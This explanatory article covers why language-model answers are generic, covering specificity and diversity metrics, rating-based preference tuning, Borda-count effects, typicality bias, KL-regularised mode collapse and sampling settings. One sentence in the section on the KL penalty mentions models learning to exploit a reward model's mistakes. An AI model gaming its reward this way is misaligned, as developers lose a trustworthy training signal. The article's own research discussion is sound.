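# Generic answers from language models: why they arise and how to get specific ones

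## What makes an answer generic

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People now ask assistants that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, questions they would once have asked a colleague or a relative. The answers are often sensible but generic. A generic answer would fit most people who might ask the question, because it uses little or nothing specific to the person who asked.

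Take the request "How should I prepare for a job interview?" Here is a general answer, invented for illustration:

> Research the company and read the job description carefully. Practise common questions, have a few examples of your achievements ready, dress professionally and arrive early.

And here is another invented answer, for someone who has an interview in three days for a post as a hospital pharmacy technician and who goes blank when an interviewer asks about mistakes:

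> Tonight, you could write down one dispensing error you made or caught, including what happened, whom you told and what changed afterwards. Tomorrow, you could practise saying it aloud until it takes under ninety seconds. I'd spend the last day on the rules for controlled drugs, which the advert mentions twice, and skip the hospital's history.

The general answer contains no errors, and it would serve an applicant for a bar job about as well as an applicant for a judgeship. The pharmacy answer would be nearly useless to either of them. It depends on facts that only the asker could supply: the role, the weak point, and the deadline. A model can't use these facts if the asker leaves them out, so generic answers are partly due to the question.

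Making an answer longer does not make it much less generic. A list of forty interview tips can include details such as arriving twelve minutes early and keeping each answer under two minutes, and still apply to nearly everyone.

### Specificity and diversity

Specificity is how much concrete, checkable or situation-dependent detail a single answer contains. Diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt (the text a user submits) differ.

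Specificity and diversity are different properties, though people confuse them. Suppose a hundred pharmacy technicians type the interview question with all their details, and the model gives each of them the same dispensing-error plan. Those answers are specific but not diverse. If a hundred people type the bare question, the model might tell one to be confident, another to do some research and another to stay calm, so the answers differ but are all vague.

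In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) gave ten models the same prompts a hundred times each. When asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, Meta's Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all hundred times. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that a model's output concentrates on one or a few of the many acceptable answers. But an article on Hawking can hold dozens of dates and discoveries, so the count doesn't measure how specific the articles were.

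Specificity and diversity can move in opposite directions. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had models write arguments about everyday moral dilemmas and worked out which values, such as respect or trust, each model favoured. In most of the models, arguments for a favoured value were more varied and less specific. Their diversity score compares arguments across many dilemmas, so the finding applies only loosely to repeated answers to one prompt. It is still a good reason not to use one score as a proxy for the other.

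### Under-specified and open-ended prompts

An under-specified prompt leaves out information that the best answer depends on. An open-ended prompt, such as "write a poem", is clear but has many equally good answers. A rough test is whether one more fact about the asker would change which answers are good. It would for the interview question, but not for someone who would be happy with any poem.

Kirsten and colleagues sort prompts by how well the question specifies what it wants and by how many valid answers exist. The examples are theirs:

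| | Limited number of valid answers | Unlimited valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specified | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |
| Correctly specified | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." | "Write a poem about AI." |

There are few continents, but the right one depends on what the asker means by "diverse". The question about lying could be answered from psychology, sociology or philosophy. The interview question belongs in the same cell as the question about lying. Adding the role and the deadline moves it down the table but not left, because there are still many good three-day plans for a pharmacy technician. Kirsten and colleagues make a similar point about personal recommendations, where more context narrows the set of valid answers but may still leave several.

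The line between underspecified and open-ended requests is blurrier in practice than in the table. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) treats open-endedness as a degree of underspecification. One of its examples is "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", where the best explanation depends on how much biology the asker knows. This view is reasonable, because almost any open question gets a better answer once the model knows something about the asker. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Missing information calls for a fuller prompt or a clarifying question, which the model asks the user before or instead of answering, whereas an open-ended request such as one for a poem needs neither.

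Questions also vary in how open-ended they are. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) read real user queries and estimated how many different reasonable answers each could have. They chose "fewer than 3" in about 19% of ratings and "more than 20" in about 35%.

Two studies estimated how often people leave out something that matters. Kirsten and colleagues took 500 questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the model GPT-4o labeled more than 75% of them as under-specified. The share among all requests is probably lower, because they kept only questions of 15 to 100 characters, which excludes the long messages in which people explain their circumstances. Malaviya and colleagues examined 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them, a little over half, needed further context.

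The missing context is mostly ordinary information. Malaviya and colleagues divide it into attributes of the user (expertise, location, age, profession) and the scope of the query (purpose, level of detail, format). In a request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the missing details are the traveller's budget, preferred activities and companions.

When a question leaves out details about the asker, a general answer is sometimes the right one. A careers adviser writing a leaflet for school leavers wants the advice that fits most people. If a model were asked about interviews with no other details and guessed that the asker was a pharmacy technician, it would nearly always be wrong. Variety is not always desirable either. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes eight types of task, and for questions with one correct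 answer, such as "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", it calls for the same answer every time.

A general answer is not necessarily neutral. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers suit people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic settings better than they suit other people. The evidence is tentative, because their human and model evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this.

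### How a model produces an answer

At each step, a language model assigns every word and piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

Suppose that after "Before the interview, research the" a model gives "company" a probability of 80%, "role" 15% and "panel" 5%. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities before the software picks the next word. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures make likely words more dominant, so at 0.5 "company" rises to about 96%. Higher temperatures make them less dominant,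 so at 2 it falls to about 59%.

A language model samples words, and different words can express the same content. Kirsten and colleagues set Google's Gemini 3 to temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5 and asked it each time for a story about a well-known chemist. The framing and prose changed, but the chemist was Antoine Lavoisier both times.

A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text. Given the interview question, it might continue with four more questions, as a web page of frequently asked questions would. One way to steer it is to put few-shot examples in the prompt, which are sample questions and answers for the model to follow. Nair and Wang gave each of their base models three examples.

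Developers usually train the base model further to make it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate good answers to example prompts. In preference tuning, they train it towards answers that human or machine raters preferred. Many developers do this with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers raters will prefer and scores the assistant's attempts. Others use direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Of the five model families that Nair and Wang compared, most used direct preference optimisation, Gemma 2 used a reward model, and Mistral had only instruction fine-tuning.

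Preference tuning can make answers generic because raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text when quality is otherwise equal. This tendency is called typicality bias. There is a formal argument that training on ratings with this bias pushes a model towards the most common answer.

### Measuring specificity

Specificity is usually measured by having a person or a model read an answer and rate it, often from 1 for vague to 5 for precise. Nair and Wang offer such a scale and describe each level, but their main results use another measure. GPT-4o arranges an argument as a tree, with the general claim at the root and supporting points branching off it, and the score is the length of the longest branch. A claim with a reason, an example of the reason and a figure for the example therefore scores higher than five unsupported claims. Nair and Wang caution that bias in the judging model may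 inflate the scores.

A rating of detail can miss whether an answer fits the person who asked. The forty-tip interview guide would score well on many such scales. *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a project that generates counselling dialogues, instead rates from 0 to 4 how far the counsellor's replies build on what the client said, and the guide would score near the bottom of that scale. Two studies can therefore both report "specificity" but measure different things.

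Ratings can also reward detail that is false. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) guards against this in answers about natural hazards. Its method splits an answer into single claims and uses several models to check whether the source documents support each hazard, place, time and intensity mentioned. The formula leaves out any kind of detail that the answer never mentions, so an answer that names the right hazard but gives no place, time or intensity gets full marks.

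Specificity scores also depend on which model does the rating. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score the same 1,946 transcripts of companies answering analysts' questions. For specificity, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.54, where 1 would mean that they put the transcripts in the same order. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the models were told to count names, dates, sums of money and similar items and divide by the number of words. The models were bad at counting. The median number of specific items ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another, and some models put the length of the text at a tenth of its true value. Two newer models, from September 2026, reached 0.61 on the ratio, against 0.37 for their predecessors. Even so, it isn't safe to compare a 4 from one model with a 3 from another.

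### Measuring diversity

Embedding similarity is a score for how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which acts as a direction in space. The score is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 when they coincide and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. To measure diversity, researchers compare every pair of answers and subtract each score from 1, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does.

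The score also reflects features other than ideas, such as topic, language and length. A metaphor that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief are roughly alike in all three. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to the same prompt that express different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, while answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that both answers are on topic, which makes any fixed cut-off for "the same answer" hard to defend.

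Jain and colleagues asked people whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different, and compared several measures with the majority verdicts. A measure of shared vocabulary had a correlation of 0.63 with those verdicts, and embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78. Models that were told what kind of difference matters for each type of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small, with eleven people in each group of annotators, but the order of the results is plausible because two jokes can share most of their words and have different punchlines.

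To find the effective number of distinct answers, researchers group answers with the same content, work out each group's share p of the total, and take exp(−Σ p ln p). Three equally common answers give 3. If some answers are more common than others, the result is less than the number of groups, because rare answers add little.

The effective number doesn't show how evenly the answers are distributed. It is 2 when two answers each make up half the total, and almost exactly 2 when one answer makes up 84% and five others make up 3.2% each, even though most users in the second case will see only the most common answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem in real data. Among 617 replies that committed to a single metaphor for time, 85% used the river, yet the effective number was 1.86, close to the value for an even split between two metaphors. They therefore also report the share of the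 most common answer.

The result also depends on which answers count as "the same". The Vendi Score, which is related to the effective number, uses the similarity between every pair of answers instead of grouping them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* calculates that similarity from overlapping runs of words, so several rewordings of one idea can be counted as several ideas. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) checks its results with an alternative in which a model judges which answers mean the same thing. That deals with rewording, but the count still doesn't reflect whether the answers are useful. A hundred vague replies to the interview question, each vague about something different, would have an effective number of 100.

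## Theory: why training on ratings favours the common answer

In theory, preference tuning makes answers more generic for two separate reasons. First, if nobody knows who is asking, advice that suits most people is safest, which explains why a single answer is vague. Second, if raters slightly prefer familiar text, training can turn that into a strong preference, which explains why repeated answers resemble one another.

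### The unknown asker

Suppose three equally large groups ask how to prepare for a job interview. They are applying for bar work, a pharmacy post and a judgeship. The model can write for one group or for everyone, and each group values the answers as follows (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Bar work | Pharmacy | Judgeship | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to bar work | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
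| Tailored to pharmacy | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Tailored to judgeship | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| General | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

No asker rates the general answer highest, but it has the highest mean rating, so it is the right choice for a model given only the question. Once the asker mentions the pharmacy, the tailored answer scores 9 and the general one still scores 6.

The model doesn't need to be certain which post the asker wants. If the chance that it's the pharmacy post is p, the pharmacy answer scores 9p + 3(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 when p is above one half. The model could also ask which group the asker belongs to. Knowing the group raises the score from 6 to 9, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than 3 points.

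This result depends on the numbers chosen. If a tailored answer scored 5 with the groups it wasn't meant for, its mean would be 6.3, and guessing which group the user belongs to would score better than giving the general answer. With ten equal groups and the original scores, the mean of a tailored answer falls to 3.6. The argument is therefore strongest where people's needs vary a lot and advice meant for someone else is nearly useless.

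### Why pooled ratings work like a vote

Developers rarely have scores like those in the table. More often, raters pick one of two answers, and the developers pool the choices of many anonymous raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but that the reward model never receives, including who the rater is and what that person needs.

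Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score u and assumes that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other is picked 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

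Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. For ratings, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer, across all raters and rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The result makes sense because fitting matches each answer's predicted win rate to its recorded one, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score.

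In the interview example, two of the three groups prefer the general answer to any given tailored one, so it wins 67% of comparisons, while a tailored answer wins 44%. The general answer therefore ranks first by vote as well as by mean.

If the tailored answers are much better and score 15 with their own group, their mean rises to 7, which is higher than the general answer's 6. But the ratings don't change, because a rater with a strong preference clicks the same button as a rater with a slight one. The general answer still wins 67% of its comparisons, and training still favours it. Training on pooled ratings can therefore produce general answers even where a tailored guess would serve people better on average.

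A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the same effect. Their options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own value to everyone. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its value to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so the average worth keeps rising up to 1. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average worth, and the Borda count is highest just below 0.8, at the best option on which raters agree. By the definition above, an option there wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the option at 1 wins 55%.

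Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In their example of "mediocrity promotion", one type of user strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers a medium length. Long and short summaries have the higher average value, but the medium length wins the vote. If raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the medium summary beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, but it would win 67% of the time if raters always picked the summary they valued more.

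Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the vote and the average rank answers in the same order if raters' disagreement about each answer is independent and follows the same pattern for every answer. A mix of tailored and general answers breaks that condition, because only the tailored answers divide raters.

### When the vote rejects the general answer

Pooled ratings can favour an answer that suits the largest group of users over one that suits everyone. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions assistant learns from its users' ratings whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from high-income families, most ratings favour leaving it out, and the assistant learns to do so, even though mentioning it would greatly help the other users and only slightly bother the majority. The resulting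 answer seems general only to the high-income users.

A compromise can lose the vote. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a model that can't tell three queries apart and must choose one strategy for all of them. One strategy comes second on every query and has the highest total value, but it loses the Borda count, 3 points to 4, to a strategy that comes first on two queries and last on the third. The interview example therefore depends on the assumption that the groups are equal in size and have different favourites. If two thirds of the askers wanted the pharmacy post, the pharmacy answer would win.

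The outcome also depends on which answers the raters compared. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which raising one answer's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two other answers, even with unlimited data. They found similar behaviour in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under the Borda count, the third of the four options won, although each political group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in the mix of comparisons changed the winner. Because the survey did not involve model answers, it shows that the problem can arise with real opinions but not how often it arises in training.

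More ratings of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons, however many there are. Developers also need other information, such as who gave each rating. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using how long raters take to choose.

Evidence suggests that hidden context matters in real preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, then measured how much of the variation in scores the text explained. The share was 0.89 for ratings of helpfulness alone and 0.77 for ratings of harmlessness alone, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two sets without labels. The missing information in that test was the rating criterion. They did not vary the asker's circumstances, so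 the link from hidden context to vague advice is still an inference.

Raters often judge answers to questions that somebody else wrote. A rater who sees only "How should I prepare for a job interview?" has no more information about the asker than the model has, so the rater may reasonably choose the general answer. If the question includes the asker's circumstances, both the rater and the reward model can take them into account.

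### Raters who prefer familiar text

The argument about familiar text doesn't require raters to differ. It requires them to share a taste for the familiar, the typicality bias described earlier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write the reward that ratings imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and r_true is how well the answer does its job. π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of familiarity because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives higher probability to usual kinds of text. The weight α is the strength of the typicality bias, and when α is zero, raters ignore familiarity. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt.

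Developers don't usually maximise the reward alone, because a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which here is the base model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution:

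π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The formula multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

The next step is to insert the reward equation. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π_ref already in the solution gives a power of 1 + α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. That leaves

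π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and also cancels. Each answer's probability is then its base probability raised to the power γ, rescaled. Any typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely.

Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of distinct jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9. If γ were 10, the first joke would appear more than 99% of the time.

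The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers. Raising the temperature to 3 afterwards wouldn't simply undo it, because temperature acts on one word at a time and would also make ungrammatical words more likely.

### How much the derivation depends on its assumptions

The derivation's main assumption is that the answers are equally good, although Zhang and colleagues note that approximate equality is enough. Higher quality can offset an answer's unfamiliarity. In the joke example, the rarest joke would become as likely as the most common one if its true reward were about 0.27 higher. The derivation therefore applies best to jokes, stories and other open-ended requests, and less well to questions where one answer is clearly right.

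The derivation also uses the base model twice, as the measure of familiarity and as the reference model for the penalty. In practice, the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. The solution then multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The result still favours familiar text, but it is no longer a power of one model's probabilities.

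Zhang and colleagues estimate α at about 0.6 from human ratings, but this figure can't be used directly to calculate γ. Their estimate uses the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.6 on the average corresponds to 0.003 on the total. γ would then be only 1.03 with β at 0.1, which would have almost no effect, but 4 with β at 0.001. The ratings support the direction of the effect, but its strength depends heavily on the penalty β and the length of the answers.

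Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly also reproduces their preference for conventional answers.

### A single peak without biased raters

A rival account needs no typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same exact solution and compare two answers, y₁ and y₂. The rescaling cancels, which leaves

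log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

The reward gap is divided by β, the strength of the penalty, so a weak penalty magnifies the gap. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other, compared with 2.7 times at a β of 0.1.

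Even a slim majority among raters can lead a model to give one answer almost every time, without any mistake by the raters or the reward model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers that 51% and 49% of raters prefer. A perfect Bradley–Terry reward model would give them rewards that differ by 0.04. With no penalty, the best policy is to give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty and equal reference probabilities, the formula gives the majority's answer a share of 60% at a β of 0.1 and 98% at 0.01.

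*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a peak to the goal of maximising average reward, not to the penalty, which it treats as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This describes the mathematics better than the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper does, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the variety of the reference model.

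*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same kind of penalty prevents mode collapse. The result is compatible with this account, although it appears to contradict it. The proof shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in 10^43, so low that no user would ever see the answer.

If two answers have exactly the same reward, the reward term in the ratio disappears, so the three jokes would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the value of β. Training would only preserve the existing imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues still count it as a failure when a good answer stays rare, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But their account explains a loss of diversity only where rewards differ. Rewards probably do differ for most open-ended requests, because a reward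 model will seldom give two poems exactly the same score.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their formula on a small artificial problem with two good options, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The reference model favoured the lower-reward option. The formula predicted that the trained model would switch to the higher-reward option when β fell below 0.132, and the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10. To remedy the problem, they propose raising the rewards of good but rare answers by the amount needed to make all good answers equally likely. In their experiments, this increased the diversity of language models' answers without lowering quality.

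### Which answer wins

The two accounts of low diversity can both be true, since typicality bias is one source of reward gaps. When answers are equally good, typicality bias makes the one that was already most common dominate, but without the bias, any answer with a slightly higher reward can dominate. For example, if the rarest of the three jokes scored 0.01 more than the others and β were 0.001, it would appear more than 99.9% of the time.

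Random choices are a useful test because no digit is a better random digit than another. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, followed two families of open models through training on fifteen such tasks. Preference tuning mostly concentrated probability on options that the base model already favoured under one wording of the request. This fits typicality bias better than arbitrary reward gaps. However, most of the narrowing had already happened during supervised fine-tuning, which neither derivation covers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model's output too varied, depending on the model and the data.

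### Familiar text and vague text

A common answer can still be detailed. Zhang and colleagues show three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. One story mentions a copy of *Wuthering Heights*, another a lipstick stain on a mug and the third a bookmark between pages 107 and 108. The stories are specific but not diverse. Typicality bias and a single peak make an answer vague only if the favoured text is vague.

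The likeliest text may often be the vaguest, because there are only a few usual ways to tell someone to research the company, but a pharmacy technician could describe countless dispensing errors. Suppose a base model gives general interview advice half the time, always in the same wording, and specific advice the other half, divided equally among five cases. The general wording has a probability of 0.5 and each specific case has 0.1. With γ at 3, the general advice rises from 50% to 96%, although it began no more common than specific advice as a whole. Real answers are much longer and no single wording comes close to 50%, so the example shows only that sharpening could make answers vaguer. Whether it does depends on whether the likeliest texts are in fact the vaguest.

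## Experiments on sampling: whether the likeliest wording is the vaguest

In the mid-2010s, researchers built dialogue systems that learned from recorded conversations and answered each message with the reply they scored as most likely. That reply was often "I don't know". For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained such a system on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and asked for its name. The top three replies were versions of "I don't know", with average log probabilities of about −0.9 (closer to zero is more likely). "My name is Robert" ranked lower, at −1.55. In a test on film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of all replies.

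"I don't know" appears in only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles, but that is a lot for one phrase. Specific replies are split among many names, ages and places, so each one is rare.

Li and colleagues' remedy was to score a reply by how much likelier it is after this particular message than in general:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The weight λ sets how heavily the system penalises replies that are common whatever the question. In an invented example, "I don't know" has a probability of 4% after a question about names and 2% on average, while "My name is Robert" has 1% and 0.01%. With λ at 1, the system chooses "My name is Robert", because the question makes that reply a hundred times as likely as usual and "I don't know" only twice as likely.

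The full penalty also penalised fluent English and produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. Another version re-ranked a list of candidate replies by how well each one predicted the message it answered. On Twitter conversations, this raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words from 0.107 to 0.270. The researchers told human judges to favour specific replies, and the judges preferred this version to the standard system by a modest margin. The better replies were already on the list, but the standard system had passed over them because it chose the likeliest one.

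### Likely text that repeats itself

In longer texts, the problem was repetition instead. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens each. When the software always chose the likeliest next token, 74% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. With beam search, which extends several likely partial texts at once and keeps the best, the figure was 29%, compared with 0.3% for human text.

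Human text was also much less predictable. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 12.4, compared with 1.5 for beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest a reason from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation avoid stating the obvious. A reader learns little from text in which every word is as predictable as possible. On this view, training a model to predict one word at a time pushes it towards "the lowest common denominator".

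That is a conjecture, and the experiment measured repetition and predictability, not vagueness. One of the beam search examples is dull but not vague. It names a scientific journal and a Mexican university, then keeps repeating the university's name.

### What the sampling settings do

Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution stopped the loops but made GPT-2's text incoherent, because tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely come up often when taken together. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.1 and almost no loops.

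Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced a later method, min-p sampling, in *Turning Up the Heat*. It multiplies the top token's probability by a fixed fraction and drops every token whose probability is below the result.

Suppose that after "Practise your" a model gives "answers" a probability of 0.5, "introduction" 0.3 and "handshake" 0.2. The settings change these as follows:

| Setting | "answers" | "introduction" | "handshake" |
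|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Top-p of 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Min-p of 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Top-p keeps two words because the first alone falls short of 0.7. Min-p sets its threshold at half the top word's probability of 0.5, or 0.25, and removes only "handshake", which falls below it.

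Top-p and min-p give the same result here but differ when the model is nearly certain. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cuts that to 34.4% and raises "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. Top-p still allows "water", while min-p removes everything except "light" and "sunlight".

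None of these settings depends on what a word means. A low temperature makes text vaguer only if the vague wording was already more likely.

### When the likeliest completion is specific

Recent evidence goes against the idea that vague wording is generally more likely. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, start from another of Grice's ideas, that a cooperative speaker says only what they have grounds for. Someone who isn't sure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can retreat to a safer claim, such as "a region in Australia". Their experiments test whether language models do the same.

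Srinivas and colleagues used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All were trained on the same public text, so researchers can look up how often a name appears in it. The test set had 4,492 items covering eight kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who owns a product. For each item, another model wrote ten general substitutes for the correct answer. For Peiper's birthplace, Victoria, these included "his hometown" and "a region in his country". That model also replaced the real names with invented ones that sounded similar. In a check of 1,000 names for each kind of fact, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

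In the first test, the models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters completed the sentences freely. They overwhelmingly produced specific completions, for invented names as well as real ones. A specific birthplace for an invented person cannot be correct, because the person does not exist. A judging model labelled the completions, and its specificity labels matched those of human annotators 87% of the time.

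The second test ruled out the possibility that the models had merely begun a specific wording and had to continue it. Srinivas and colleagues compared the average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of probability, of general, correct completions and specific, wrong ones. The smaller models gave higher probability to the general completions, while the larger models gave higher probability to the specific, wrong ones. The tendency towards specific wording grew with model size and with the amount of context in the prompt.

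A simple classifier could use the internal activity of models with more than 2 billion parameters to rank a real name above an invented one more than 90% of the time. These larger models therefore had information that distinguished the two kinds of name, but it did not make their completions more cautious.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models store rare names poorly, while general phrases consist of common words. Larger models can reproduce the style of encyclopaedias and news reports, which are full of specific details. This could also explain the generic answers of the earlier dialogue systems, which were small and had learned from film scripts, where "I don't know" is an ordinary line.

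The comparison may favour specific completions. Few people would write that a cyclist "was born in his hometown", so that phrase may have a low probability because it is odd, not because it is general. The likeliest wording is probably whatever people usually write in that position. For these sentences, that is a name, such as a place in a biography, but much published interview advice is general, so the likeliest interview tip may well be "research the company".

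If so, the sharpening described in the theory would not make every answer vaguer. In factual sentences, it could make a large model more likely to state a precise detail, including a false one.

### What a higher temperature adds

No sampling setting can supply missing facts about the person asking. Raising the temperature to 2, for example, won't reveal that the interview is for a pharmacy post. But a higher temperature might bring out good answers that rarely appear otherwise, and researchers have mostly tested that possibility.

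In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible, from recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. The word "diversity" can obscure this distinction. Random letters would be very diverse but would have almost no recall, because they cover almost nothing a person might write.

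The simplest test was a small arithmetic task in which some numbers were rare in the training data, to mimic good answers that a model hasn't learned well enough. Raising the temperature at first helped the model produce the rare numbers, but beyond a certain point recall fell, eventually to zero.

Raising the temperature helped even less in the more realistic tests. Verine and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 models 165 programming problems, defining precision as the share solved on the first attempt and recall as the extra share solved within 100 attempts. For stories written from short prompts, recall measured how well the models covered the range of human stories. In both tasks, recall rose little or not at all as the temperature went up, then declined.

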